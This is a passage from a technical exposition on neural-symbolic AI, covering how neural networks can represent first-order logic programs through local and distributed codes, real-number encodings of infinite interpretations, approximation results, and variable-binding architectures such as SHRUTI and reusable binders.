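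On a real computer, whose numbers have limited precision, having infinitely many atoms therefore doesn't by itself rule out a local code. It does so only if the network must represent every interpretation exactly, and in that case limited precision rules out every other code too. A shared code can use fewer units, but if it has to allow for every assignment, it can pack at most 16 atoms into each 16-bit unit on average, so a local code for the same atoms needs at most 16 times as many units.

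### Finite bases that are too large anyway

Without function symbols, the Herbrand base is finite but can still be enormous. A language with 1,000 constants and one two-place predicate has 1,000² = 1,000,000 ground atoms, and one with a three-place predicate instead has a billion.

Rules can require more units than atoms do. The rule "grandparent(X, Z) if parent(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z)" has three variables, so with 1,000 constants it has a billion ground instances. The 1994 construction would need a hidden unit for each instance, although the two predicates have only two million ground atoms between them. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls writing out all ground formulas "full grounding". Some systems work this way. Markov logic networks, which combine logic with probability, can use a graph with a node for every ground atom and an edge between any two atoms that occur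 in the same ground formula, though they can also use only part of the graph.

With data such as images, even a finite set of ground atoms can be too large for anyone to build a unit for each one. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) discuss a network that takes images of two handwritten digits and classifies whether the first digit is smaller. In logical terms, it computes a two-place predicate whose arguments are images of 28 × 28 pixels. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸, so the predicate has roughly 10³⁷⁷⁶ ground atoms, one for each ordered pair of images.

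The network avoids the problem by putting the arguments into its input units and using one output unit for the truth value. That output unit can give the truth value of every ground atom of the predicate, but only one atom at a time, as in the earlier four-unit network for R₁ and R₂. D'Avila Garcez and Odense report that most modern neural-symbolic methods for first-order logic encode atoms in this way. These methods can do without a unit per atom because they don't require the activations at any one moment to represent a complete interpretation, which matters more here than the size of the base.

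### Storing the rules instead of their consequences

The weakest premise seems to be that the network must be able to represent any interpretation. This requirement comes from the decision to build a network that computes T_P on whole interpretations. The even/odd program has only three rules, although its intended model M is infinite. Someone who knows the rules can work out whether 1,000 is even without listing M. A network could likewise keep the rules in its weights and use its activations only for the current question.

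Representing rules takes far less capacity than representing arbitrary interpretations. A program is a finite text, so one could list all programs in order of length and number them, but one can't number all interpretations this way. Most interpretations are therefore not the only fixed point of any program, yet a network that can represent every interpretation needs the capacity for these too.

Even repeated application of T_P doesn't need them all. Starting from the empty interpretation, the even/odd program produces the following sequence, with numbers written in place of terms:

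| Passes | *even* is true of | *odd* is true of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | 0 | every number |
| 2 | every number | every number except 0 |
| 3 | every number except 1 | nothing |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 and 2 | every number except 0 |

After k passes, the first k atoms have the right truth value and the next one is wrong. Four of the six interpretations contain infinitely many atoms, but each takes only a few words to describe. The run produces one interpretation per pass, so one could number them all. The uncountably many others matter only if the network has to start from an arbitrary interpretation.

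A network could also add units when it needs them. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes systems that assign general-purpose units to the terms and rules that come up in a proof, so the number of these units depends on the length of the proof, not the size of the Herbrand base. This works because a proof is finite and mentions only finitely many atoms. But nobody can fix the number of units in advance. Bader and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that one can't generally determine how many copies of a rule a proof will need, and that even programs without function symbols may need exponentially many.

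However, growth alone would not allow a network to represent every interpretation. If its units have limited precision, a network of any given finite size has finitely many states, so the states of all sizes together are countable. There are uncountably many interpretations, so some would have no state to represent them. Growing networks are workable because they represent only what a particular proof requires.

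Explicit rules would also help with McCarthy's complaint. His second example was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud by adjusting 20,000 weights. A person who hears that the letter Q stands for the sound "ch" in the standard transcription of Chinese can use this immediately. McCarthy wrote, "Clearly this isn't accomplished by instantly adjusting thousands of synaptic connections." Adding a single line to a logic program can change any number of atoms, while a network that stores only the consequences has to change its record of each atom separately.

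### Finite descriptions of infinite models

Besold and colleagues use the shortest possible program to show how quickly the consequences become infinite. It consists of one fact with a variable:

```
p(X).
```

Applying T_P once to any interpretation makes p true of every term in the language. A network could not list the infinitely many atoms that are now true, but "p is true of everything" describes the result completely. So perhaps a network could store such descriptions instead of interpretations.

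*Finding Regular Herbrand Models for CHCs using Answer Set Programming* (2025), which is about checking computer programs, uses tree automata as descriptions. A tree automaton works through a term from the inside out and gives each part one of a finite number of states. For M, two states are enough. Call them E and O:

- The term 0 gets state E.
- If a term has state E, its successor gets state O.
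- If a term has state O, its successor gets state E.
- even(t) is true if t has state E, and odd(t) is true if t has state O.

To check odd(s(s(s(0)))), the automaton goes through the states E, O, E and O, so the atom is true.

In this language every term is a chain of s's, so an ordinary finite-state machine can also compute an atom's truth value by reading its term one symbol at a time. Bader and Hitzler recall that for every finite-state machine there is a network of threshold units with the same behaviour. A small network of these units can therefore compute the correct truth value for every atom in the infinite base. This is consistent with the counting bound because the network represents one particular interpretation rather than an arbitrary one, and it receives the term over time.

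In such a network, infinitely many atoms share a unit for state E, yet the unit is easy to interpret. It means that the part of the term read so far names an even number. A code can therefore be as easy to read as a local one even when infinitely many atoms share a unit.

Not every model has a description of this kind. Consider another program with one line:

```
equal(X, X).
```

Suppose an automaton with k states could describe the rule's model. Two different numbers from 0 to k, i and j, must then have terms that end up in the same state. Because the automaton reads the two arguments separately, it must give the same answer for equal(i, i) and equal(j, i), but only equal(i, i) is true. So no finite number of states is enough to describe the model, even though the rule is very short.

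*On the Expressivity and Applicability of Model Representation Formalisms* (2019) proves a more general limit on three common notations for describing models. If no variable may occur twice in a term or literal, none of them can describe a model of formulas that have only infinite models. (A finite model has finitely many objects, so different terms may name the same object. The states E and O provide a finite model of the even/odd rules.) Finding a description can also be hard. A search for a finite model ends if one exists but, as *Beyond the Elementary Representations of Program Invariants over Algebraic Data Types* (2021) explains, the search runs forever if there are only infinite models.

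Besold and colleagues also considered the "rational models" notation that Bornscheuer proposed in 1996, but no upper limit on the size of such a description can be computed in advance. They knew of no other finite notation and went back to approximating complete interpretations. No finite notation could describe every interpretation, because there are uncountably many interpretations and only countably many finite descriptions.

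Storing the program itself avoids the search for a description and saves space, but answering then takes more time. Working out whether 1,000 is even takes about 2,000 steps with the even/odd rules, two for each number. Logic programs can express any computable function, so for some programs no method can always determine whether an atom follows. A network that stores only the rules may therefore need unlimited time to answer.

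### Sharing without spreading

The infinity argument shows that many atoms must share a unit, but not that an atom must be spread over several units. Suppose there are three units with unlimited precision. The first can represent atoms 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second atoms 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third the rest. Each unit stores the truth values of its own atoms in the digits of its activation, as in the earlier example of 0.101. Each atom then depends on exactly one unit, even though every unit represents infinitely many atoms. The same method works for any number of units.

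Whether this code counts as a distributed representation depends on the definition. Hinton and colleagues require both spreading and sharing, so by their definition the code isn't distributed and the 2004 claim is false. If sharing is enough, as in van Gelder's thesis, the code is distributed and the claim holds under the three premises. Bader and colleagues presumably meant something close to the second definition, because the same paper describes a code that puts an entire interpretation into one real number.

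The premises therefore prove only a modest version of the claim. A finite network that can represent every interpretation of an infinite Herbrand base at one moment must have units that infinitely many atoms share, and it needs unlimited precision to represent them all exactly. The broader version, that any network for first-order logic will have a distributed code in Hinton's sense, is only plausible. Limited precision doesn't prove it either, since each 16-bit unit could represent 16 atoms of its own, with no atom spread across units. The better reason to expect spreading is that ordinary training doesn't favor keeping atoms in separate units, which applies equally to a language with three propositions.

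## Coding an infinite interpretation as real numbers

A real number has infinitely many digits, so a unit whose activation has unlimited precision can hold infinitely many truth values. In 1999, Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr used this to connect first-order programs with neural networks. In *Logic Programs, Iterated Function Systems, and Recurrent Radial Basis Function Networks*, Bader and Hitzler called the 1999 proposal the only approach they knew of that handled infinitely many atoms, apart from work on networks that learn to store terms.

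The code needs a level mapping that gives each atom a number of its own, as the numbering of the even/odd atoms does. Write |A| for the number of atom A and choose a base b. The code of an interpretation I is

ι(I) = the sum of b^(−|A|) over all atoms A in I.

The interpretation becomes a number in base b whose digit in place |A| after the point is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. The 1999 paper used b = 4.

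In the intended model M of the even/odd program, atoms 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and so on are true, so the digits 1001 repeat forever. Each block of four digits is worth 64 + 1 = 65 in units of its last place, which gives

ι(M) = 65/256 + 65/256² + 65/256³ + … = 65/255 ≈ 0.2549.

To decode the number, multiply it by 4, take the whole part as the next digit, and continue with the remainder:

- 0.2549 × 4 = 1.0196, so the first digit is 1 and even(0) is true.
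- 0.0196 × 4 = 0.0784, so the second digit is 0 and odd(0) is false.
- 0.0784 × 4 = 0.3137, so the third digit is 0 and even(s(0)) is false.
- 0.3137 × 4 = 1.2549, so the fourth digit is 1 and odd(s(0)) is true.

The remainder is 0.2549 again, and the cycle starts over.

### The gaps between codes

If every atom is true, the code is 0.111… in base 4, or 1/3, the largest possible value. The code is at most 0.0111…, or 1/12, if even(0) is false and at least 1/4 if it is true, so no interpretation has a code between 1/12 and 1/4. The second atom opens a smaller gap in each of the two remaining intervals, the third opens one in each of the next four, and so on. After n atoms, 2ⁿ intervals are left, one for each way of assigning truth values to those atoms. Their total length is 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ.

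The points that remain after all the cuts are exactly the codes. They form a version of the Cantor set, which has total length zero but contains as many points as the real line.

In base 2 there would be no gaps, and the code would be ambiguous. The numbers 0.1000… and 0.0111… are equal in base 2, so the interpretation {even(0)} would have the same code as the interpretation that makes every atom except even(0) true. Any whole-number base above 2 avoids this.

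The gaps also give distances between codes a logical meaning. Suppose two interpretations first disagree on atom n. Even if all the later digits work against this difference, their base-4 codes are at least

4⁻ⁿ − (4⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + 4⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …) = 4⁻ⁿ − 4⁻ⁿ/3 = (2/3) × 4⁻ⁿ

apart. Two codes can therefore be very close only if the interpretations agree on a long run of atoms from the start of the numbering. A small error in a network's output damages only atoms far down the list.

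### From the operator to a continuous function

T_P now becomes a function on numbers, which Bader and Hitzler write as f_P. This function decodes the input number into an interpretation, applies T_P, and encodes the result. A network with one input unit and one output unit could compute f_P, provided that a network can approximate it.

f_P must be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the output. For acyclic programs whose atoms all have different numbers, it is continuous because every rule derives an atom from atoms with lower numbers. If two interpretations first disagree on atom n, the results of applying T_P agree on atoms 1 to n, so their codes differ by at most 4⁻ⁿ/3. The codes of the original interpretations differ by at least twice this bound. Each application of T_P therefore at least halves the distance between any two codes.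 Bader and Hitzler give the factor for a general base b as 1/(b − 2). For b = 3 the factor is 1, which does not guarantee that the distance shrinks, so 4 is the smallest whole-number base that does.

Repeated halving draws every starting point towards the same fixed point. For the even/odd program, starting from the empty interpretation, the codes approach ι(M) even faster:

| Passes | First six digits | Code | Distance from ι(M) |
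|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000 | 0 | 0.2549 |
| 1 | 110101 | 0.3167 | 0.0618 |
| 2 | 101111 | 0.2708 | 0.0159 |
| 3 | 100010 | 0.2510 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 100100 | 0.2539 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 100111 | 0.2551 | 0.0002 |

The digits of M begin 100110, and as before, each pass corrects one more.

Some programs do not give a continuous function. For example, the rule "p if q(X)" makes p true if q holds of at least one thing. If q is false of everything, p is false. Making q true of a single very large number barely changes the input code, but it makes p true, so the output jumps. The discontinuity arises because the variable X occurs in the body of the rule but not in its head. Hitzler and colleagues proved that T_P is continuous for every program without such variables, including programs that are not acyclic.

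### What Funahashi's theorem guarantees

In 1989, Ken-Ichi Funahashi proved that networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of numbers. For every ε > 0, some network's output differs from the function by less than ε everywhere on the set. The Cantor set is closed and bounded, so the theorem applies to f_P whenever T_P is continuous.

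If a network for an acyclic program feeds its output back into its input, its total error stays below ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + … = 2ε, because each pass adds an error of at most ε and at least halves the errors from earlier passes. Hitzler and colleagues derive a similar bound for other programs, but it requires a Lipschitz constant, a fixed limit on how much f_P can stretch distances. They wrongly infer from continuity alone that such a limit exists. Bader and Hitzler report Howard Blair's counterexample, the program "p(X) if p(f(X, X))". Its operator is continuous, but no numbering of its atoms gives such a limit.

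For programs with jumps, Hitzler and colleagues tried a second approximation theorem, which does not require continuity but allows the network to be wrong on a small part of the number line. The codes all lie in the Cantor set, which has length zero, so such a network could be wrong about every one of them. For interpretations with finitely many true atoms or finitely many false ones, they recovered a weaker guarantee that some input very close to the right code produces an output very close to the right answer.

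Even in the continuous case, the theorem does not specify the weights or the number of hidden units. Bader and colleagues wrote in 2004 that their result provided "no means of actually obtaining an approximating network" from a given program. They blamed this gap on distributed representation.

### Building the network from constant pieces

Witzel (2005) soon closed this gap in *Integrating First-Order Logic Programs And Connectionist Systems*, which shows how to calculate the structure and weights of an approximating network for programs in which every variable in a rule's body also appears in its head. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler (2007) explain the method in *Connectionist Model Generation*, using the even/odd program as an example.

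First, choose a level n and ignore all atoms after it. For n = 3, this leaves the three variable-free rules from the previous section: even(0) is a fact, even(s(0)) requires odd(0), and odd(0) requires that even(0) is false. Their conditions mention only even(0) and odd(0), so four cases cover every input. Within each case the output is constant:

| even(0), odd(0) in the input | Range of input codes | First three output digits | Output code |
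|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 0 to 0.0208 | 110 | 0.3125 |
| false, true | 0.0625 to 0.0833 | 111 | 0.3281 |
| true, false | 0.25 to 0.2708 | 100 | 0.25 |
| true, true | 0.3125 to 0.3333 | 101 | 0.2656 |

Three hidden threshold units are now enough, one for each step from one constant to the next. Their thresholds lie in the gaps, say at 0.04, 0.17 and 0.29, and their outgoing weights are the heights of the steps, 0.0156, −0.0781 and 0.0156. The output unit adds the weights of the active hidden units to a constant, 0.3125.

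If the input is ι(M) = 0.2549, the first two hidden units are active, and the output is 0.3125 + 0.0156 − 0.0781 = 0.25. In base 4 this is 0.100, so even(0) is true and the next two atoms are false, as in M. The network can also find M when its output is fed back as input. Starting from 0, it outputs 0.3125, 0.2656, and then 0.25 forever.

One can make the network trainable by replacing each threshold unit with a steep sigmoid. A sigmoid changes gradually, but most of the change can occur inside a gap that contains no codes. The small errors that remain on either side can be kept within half the permitted error, leaving the other half for the error from the cut-off at level n.

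Witzel calculates how many atoms from the start of the list to keep. Codes that agree on the first n atoms differ by at most b⁻ⁿ/(b − 1), so for base 3 and a permitted error of 0.02, three atoms are enough. For acyclic programs, the same cut-off works for any number of passes. In other programs, an atom can depend on higher-numbered atoms, so precision can drop with every pass, and one has to fix the number of passes in advance.

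The method's weakness is that the number of pieces grows exponentially with n. The output depends on the first n − 1 atoms, which have 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of truth values, so there are 4 pieces for n = 3 but 524,288 for n = 20. The network needs one fewer hidden unit than there are pieces. In the even/odd program, no two neighbouring pieces can merge, because each atom fixes the truth value of the next one.

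Twenty atoms cover only *even* and *odd* for the numbers 0 to 9, and the 1994 construction handles them with 60 units. Putting all the atoms into one number saves many input and output units, but this construction adds even more hidden units. Funahashi's theorem does not rule out smaller networks.

### Using passes instead of units

Bader and Hitzler had already found a very different network, which needs few hidden units but has to run several times to compute one application of T_P. They noticed that graphs of f_P look like fractals, because they consist of small copies of themselves. An iterated function system is a set of functions that each shrink a picture and move it, and applying them repeatedly produces a fractal.

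They worked through a close variant of the even/odd program, and the same calculation works for the program here. Split an input code x into its first two digits and the number x′ that the remaining digits form. Then

f_P(x) = c + f_P(x′)/16,

where c depends only on the first two digits:

| First two digits | c |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0.2969 |
| 01 | 0.3125 |
| 10 | 0.2344 |
| 11 | 0.25 |

The equation holds because the same rules apply to every number. The first two digits are the truth values of even(0) and odd(0), the next two are those of even(1) and odd(1), and the same relation connects each pair to the next.

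The network has one hidden unit for each of the four cases. On each pass, the unit for the current pair of digits adds its constant to a running total. The network then moves to the next pair and divides the scale by 16. For ι(M), the pairs are 10, 01, 10, 01 and so on, so the total starts at 0.2344 and rises to 0.2539, 0.2548 and 0.2549.

After ten passes, the smaller network is as accurate as the one with 524,287 hidden units. It approximates f_P by using repeated passes instead of more units. It is also closer in form to the program, because its four units deal with *even* and *odd* for the number k − 1 on pass k. The same units therefore serve every number, much as the variable X does in a rule.

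How few units are needed depends on the program and its numbering. If the graph of f_P has no exact repetition on such a small scale, Bader and Hitzler can still approximate f_P, provided it has a Lipschitz constant, but the number of hidden units doubles with each further atom. Guaranteeing a given accuracy in advance also requires knowing the constant, which they had no general method for finding. According to the 2004 paper, established training methods would destroy the logical structure of these networks.

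### Several numbers instead of one

A real computer can store only a limited number of digits of the code. Each base-4 digit takes up two bits, even though the code uses only the digits 0 and 1, so a 32-bit number holds only 16 atoms, as Bader and colleagues note. For the even/odd program, this covers the numbers up to 7.

The remedy is to divide the atoms among several numbers. In the two-dimensional version, one number encodes the even atoms and the other encodes the odd atoms. M then has the code (0.1010…, 0.0101…) in base 4, or about (0.2667, 0.0667), and two 32-bit numbers can store 32 atoms. With enough numbers, the code can be as precise as needed. Each atom is stored in only one number, as in the earlier example with three units. In the limit of one atom per number, the code becomes local again.

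The codes now lie in a square instead of on a line. Each new level of atoms divides each square into four smaller ones with gaps between them. The hidden layer has one unit for each small square. These units compete, so only the unit whose square contains the input becomes active, and its outgoing weights give the output. In the smallest example by Bader and colleagues, four hidden units represent the four combinations of truth values of even(0) and odd(0).

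More dimensions solve the problem of precision, but they do not reduce the number of cases. A network with one hidden unit for each combination of truth values of 32 atoms would need 2³² hidden units, more than four billion. Training can reduce this number by adding units only where they are useful.

### The training experiments

In 2007, Bader and colleagues tested whether such a network could learn the even/odd program. They started it from a program that was wrong in both of its rules:

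```
even(s(X)) if not odd(X).
odd(X)     if even(X).
```

Each training example paired a randomly chosen interpretation with the result of applying the correct program's T_P to it, both written as codes.

For each example, the training procedure adjusts only the winning hidden unit. The winner is the unit that shares the smallest nested square with the input, and ordinary distance breaks ties. The procedure moves this unit towards the centre of that square and its outgoing weights towards the correct output. If a unit accumulates too much error, the procedure adds another unit in the part of the square where most of the error occurs. It also removes units that contribute little.

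Lenient settings, which removed units less readily, reduced the error but let the number of units grow, while strict settings made the network much smaller but raised the error. Bader and colleagues chose the lenient settings for the remaining tests, based partly on intuition and partly on trial runs.

They also compared their system with Supervised Growing Neural Gas, an established method that adds units during training but is not tailored to the Cantor set. The two started similarly, but Supervised Growing Neural Gas soon stopped improving while its number of units kept growing. Bader and colleagues conceded that their settings for this method might be far from optimal, so the comparison is only modest evidence for the specialised design.

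To test robustness, they trained a network on 5,000 examples, removed a random third of its hidden units and continued training. The error rose slightly above the target and soon fell back, and the number of units returned to its earlier level. When a unit disappears, its neighbours take over its part of the square, so only the results for that part are lost. But the network kept receiving correct examples after the damage, so new learning also contributed to the recovery.

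The last test was whether a trained network could find the model M. Bader and colleagues trained a network from scratch until its error was below the target, connected its outputs to its inputs, and started it from five random points in the square, which did not have to be codes of interpretations. All five runs settled close to the code of M within six passes, about as many as T_P itself needs to correct the atoms that matter at this precision. The network had learned T_P well enough to be applied repeatedly, which is harder than computing T_P correctly once.

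The experiments were small, and Bader and colleagues called the results preliminary. The networks in the plotted runs had no more than 80 hidden units, and 80 separate regions can distinguish all combinations of truth values for at most six atoms, namely *even* and *odd* for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The examples all came from one target program with three rules. Still, a network that started without any rules learned a usable approximation of a first-order operator, and Bader and colleagues knew of no earlier system that could both learn and reason in this way.

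### Why the network is still hard to read

Someone who knows how the atoms are numbered can decode any accurate output of these networks atom by atom, to the available precision. The hidden layer is harder to interpret, even before training.

The network for n = 3 has three hidden units. The outgoing weight of the second unit, −0.0781, is the sum of −1/16 from the rule for odd(0) and −1/64 from the rule for even(s(0)). The rule for even(s(0)) also accounts for the weights of the other two hidden units, 1/64 each. The second unit therefore helps to encode both rules, and the rule for even(s(0)) is spread over all three units. The hidden layer meets both of Hinton's conditions with respect to the rules, although the network has not been trained. The input and output units each encode many atoms, but no atom is spread over several units.

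Competing hidden units are easier to describe because each stands for one region of the space of interpretations, such as all interpretations in which even(0) is true and odd(0) is false. Each unit therefore corresponds to a row of a truth table. The effect of "odd(0) if not even(0)" appears in every row, mixed with the effects of all the other rules. No part of the network connects it with "odd(s(0)) if not even(s(0))", so the network doesn't represent the variable that made the program short.

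Training makes the rows less exact. If a unit covers some inputs for which odd(0) should become true and others for which it should stay false, its outgoing weight for the *odd* atoms settles between 0.25 and 0. The midpoint, 0.125, is 0.02 in base 4, and the digit 2 doesn't stand for any truth value.

The encoding and the network also depend on how the atoms are numbered. Suppose we swap the two atoms for each number, so that odd(0) is atom 1 and even(0) is atom 2. The digits of M then repeat 0110 instead of 1001, and its code is 20/255, or about 0.0784, instead of 0.2549. T_P is still continuous, so Funahashi's theorem still guarantees an approximating network, but with different weights and thresholds. In a network with one unit per atom, renumbering the atoms only changes the order of the units. Guaranteeing that distances shrink restricts the numbering, because no atom may depend on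 one with a higher number. The even/odd program has only one such numbering without gaps, since each atom depends on the one before it, but programs with unrelated predicates have many.

The numbering also determines how much each atom matters in training. A wrong truth value for atom 1 changes the code by 0.25, while one for atom 10 changes it by about 0.000001. If error is measured as the distance between codes, the first mistake counts about 260,000 times as much as the second. Bader and colleagues consider this useful because the designer can put important atoms first. But a network can also reach a low error without learning anything about most of the atoms.

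Bader and colleagues thought that extracting first-order rules would need entirely new ideas, and they suggested two starting points. One was to turn many candidate programs into networks and choose the program whose network has weights closest to the trained network's. They recognized that this would first require a suitable measure of distance between networks. This seems a serious difficulty, because networks with different numbers of hidden units may compute nearly the same function, and reordering the hidden units changes the list of weights but not the output. The other was to adapt methods of fractal image compression, which search for a short set of shrinking functions that reproduce a given picture. For a network like the one with four hidden units, those functions would at least reflect the repetition that a variable expresses.

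Lehmann, in *Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, describes two further lines of work. The first, which led to a joint article with Bader and Hitzler, aimed to extract propositional programs that are correct and as simple as possible. The second treated extraction as a problem for inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that explain given examples. Lehmann tested several existing systems for this. The approach can produce rules with variables and, like the querying methods for propositional rules, doesn't require interpreting the hidden units. To apply it to a network with the real-number code, one would first have to use the numbering to translate the network's inputs and outputs back into atoms.

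## Representing variables without a unit for every atom

A network can represent the rules themselves and hold only the atoms that matter for the current question, instead of coding a whole infinite interpretation as real numbers. It then needs to record which object currently fills which role, which researchers call *binding*. Without binding, a network with active units for John, Mary and loving can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

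*From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes two ways of using a rule with variables. Grounding works with the relevant ground instances of the rule. Proof-based methods keep the variables and give them values only when a step of the proof needs them.

### Choosing which instances to write out

Seda and Lane's approach, with a unit for each atom in a finite part of the ground program, needs no new kind of network. The difficulty is the number of instances. For example, take this rule:

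```
located_in(X, Z) if located_in(X, Y) and located_in(Y, Z).
```

Like the grandparent rule, it has three variables. On a standard test set with 40,943 objects, a rule of this form has about 69 trillion ground instances.

Most instances are irrelevant to any given question. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* describes a family of methods that work backwards from the question and keep only the instances within two limits, width and depth. The width is how many of an instance's conditions may be missing from the known facts. The depth is how many rules a proof may apply in sequence. Suppose the question is whether Italy is in Europe. With width 0 and depth 1, the search keeps only instances whose conditions are both known, such as Italy being in Southern Europe and Southern Europe being in Europe. With width 1 and depth 2, one condition may be unknown, and the search tries to derive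 it with another rule.

The depth limit affects the results. The researchers removed facts from a data set about countries so that finding an answer took one, two or three steps. For the three-step questions, only a search of depth 3 gave good results with every system they tested.

More instances can slow training, however, and don't always improve accuracy. On the set with 40,943 objects, full grounding was infeasible. The researchers measured how highly each system ranked the correct answer, on a scale where 100 means it always came first. A system without rules scored 42.7. Adding one kind of rule-based network raised this to 44.2 with width 0 and depth 1, and to 45.6 with width 1 and depth 2, but the deeper search almost tripled the training time. On a set of family relationships, the deeper search lowered another network's score from 94.0 to 91.8. The researchers suggest that unnecessary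 atoms make networks generalise worse, and cite a theoretical bound on the error that rises with the size of the graph. The bound is consistent with the results, but it is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that size caused them.

These systems are less local than Seda and Lane's. Each atom they keep still has its own place in the network, but that place holds a vector computed from the vectors of the atom's constants. Italy's vector therefore contributes to every atom about Italy. The networks train well with ordinary methods, and they process all instances of a rule with the same weights, an idea that graph neural networks take further. However, they can't handle function symbols, which the paper excludes from the start, or derive any conclusion whose proof is longer than the depth limit.

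### Binding by firing in phase

SHRUTI, a system by Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde, uses time to avoid writing out instances. In *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1990), they gave every constant, predicate and predicate argument its own unit. Active units fire in a repeating rhythm, and two units that fire at the same point in the rhythm are bound to each other.

Their example has two rules. If someone gives a recipient an object, the recipient owns it, and owners can sell what they own. *Give* has units for the giver, the recipient and the object, while *own* and *can-sell* each have units for a person and an object. A rule is a set of connections between arguments. For instance, the recipient unit of *give* connects to the owner unit of *own*, which connects to the seller unit of *can-sell*. Suppose the network receives the fact that John gave Mary a book:

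| Point in the rhythm | Constant | At the start | After one period | After two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | giver | giver | giver |
| 2 | Mary | recipient | recipient, owner | recipient, owner, seller |
| 3 | Book | object given | object given, object owned | object given, object owned, object for sale |

After two periods, the owner and seller units fire in time with the unit for Mary, and the network has inferred that Mary owns the book and can sell it. If each period lasts 10 milliseconds, this takes 20 milliseconds, however many other rules the network contains. The variable for the recipient is represented by a connection that passes on the timing of whichever constant fills that role.

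With 1,000 constants, *own* has a million ground atoms, but SHRUTI needs only the 1,000 units for the constants and a few for the relation. The code for an atom meets both of Hinton's conditions for a distributed representation, because several units together represent "Mary owns the book" and the owner unit helps represent all million atoms. Yet each unit stands for one named symbol, so anyone who can see when the units fire can read the code. Shastri and Ajjanagadde chose separate units for predicates and arguments because, they argued, patterns over a common pool of units could not support many rules firing at once.

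Each fact in long-term memory does have its own unit. The unit for "John gave Mary the book" receives a signal from *give*. Each active argument of *give* blocks this signal unless the argument fires together with the right constant. An argument without a value is inactive and does not block the signal, so the same unit also works for the question of whether anyone gave Mary something. The network therefore needs units only for known facts, not for every possible fact.

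The rhythm limits how many objects the network can handle at once. If a pulse lasts 1 millisecond and the period is 10 milliseconds, at most ten objects can pulse at separate times, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde considered seven more realistic. The journal version, *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1993), relates this limit to the capacity of human working memory. Timing errors also limit the length of a chain of rules. If each connection shifts a pulse by up to 5% of its width, then in the worst case the pulses of seven objects stay separate for only four steps, and those of five objects for ten steps.

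More seriously, the basic system can hold only one temporary fact per predicate. Suppose Mary owns a book and John owns a ball. The owner unit would have to fire with both Mary and John, and the object unit with both the book and the ball, so nothing would show who owns which. *Multiple Instantiation of Predicates in a Connectionist Rule-Based Reasoner* extends the system to k facts per predicate, where k is fixed in advance. It also lets a rule feed into itself, but only up to k levels. This isn't a general solution, because no fixed k is enough for every proof.

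SHRUTI has no function symbols either. It handles nested structures badly because, as Love notes in a paper on binding by synchrony, firing together has no direction and doesn't distinguish the role from its filler. In "John knows that Mary owns the book", the object of *knows* is a whole fact, which occupies several points in the rhythm and has no point of its own.

Shastri and Ajjanagadde also left open how a network would learn its rules, though Bader and Hitzler report that later versions of SHRUTI could do very basic learning. In 2004, Bader and colleagues gave SHRUTI as an example of a non-standard architecture that is hard to train with established methods.

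### Networks that match terms

Proofs with function symbols require *unification*, which means finding values for variables that make two expressions identical. For example, parent(mother(U), U) and parent(Y, anne) become identical if U is anne and Y is mother(anne).

*A Structured Connectionist Unification Algorithm* (Hölldobler, 1990) describes a network that finds such values in parallel. It treats unification as grouping terms that must be equal. In the example, the second arguments must be equal, so U and anne belong in one group. The first arguments must be equal too, so Y and mother(U) belong in another. The solution is the finest grouping that satisfies all such requirements, which equates nothing unnecessarily. If a group would have to contain two different constants, such as anne and john, unification is impossible.

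The code is completely local. Bader and colleagues report that the number of units grows with the square of the size of the terms, and the number of connections with the cube. This is roughly as expected, because equality relates two expressions, while inferring "A equals C" from "A equals B" and "B equals C" involves three. Bader and colleagues added that it was "not obvious at all" how such a network could learn.

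A network that matches two terms is only one part of a reasoning system. CHCL, a system that Hölldobler developed with Franz Kurfess, assumes that a proof uses each rule only once, so it excludes even quite simple proofs. For example, a proof that Anne's maternal grandmother is her grandparent uses the rule "the mother of U is a parent of U" twice, once for Anne and once for Anne's mother.

### Reusable binders

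The general-purpose units mentioned earlier, which a network assigns as a proof requires, are the binders of Gadi Pinkas, Priscila Lima and Shimon Cohen, and they solve the problem of repeated rules. The survey by Besold and colleagues, which Pinkas and Lima co-wrote, describes them. Two items are bound if and only if some binder points to both. A binder can also point to other binders, which allows nesting. In simplified form, if one binder points to "mother" and "anne", and a second points to "mother" and the first binder, the second stands for mother(mother(anne)).

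The network finds a proof by reducing a number called its energy, which adds up penalties for violated constraints. Let X, Y and Z be on-off units. One constraint requires Z to be on if X and Y are both on, with a penalty of 1. Another requires at least one of X and Y to be on, with a penalty of 2. The energy is then

E = XY(1 − Z) + 2(1 − X)(1 − Y).

If every unit is off, E is 2. Switching X on reduces E to 0, which means both constraints are satisfied. For logical inference, the constraints describe what counts as a valid proof, so a state with the lowest possible energy represents a valid proof.

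Besold and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who is a grandparent of Anne. The network retrieves the rule about mothers twice, with different values for U, retrieves the rule about grandparents once, and settles on the answer mother(mother(anne)). Other rules in its long-term memory stay out of working memory because the proof doesn't need them.

For a proof of length n and a knowledge base of size k, the working memory grows as n log k. The logarithm presumably reflects the size of a pointer, since about 10 on-off units can address 1,000 items and about twice as many can address a million. A network with a unit for every atom would need 1,000 times as many units if the number of atoms grew by that factor. Any binder can also replace a faulty one.

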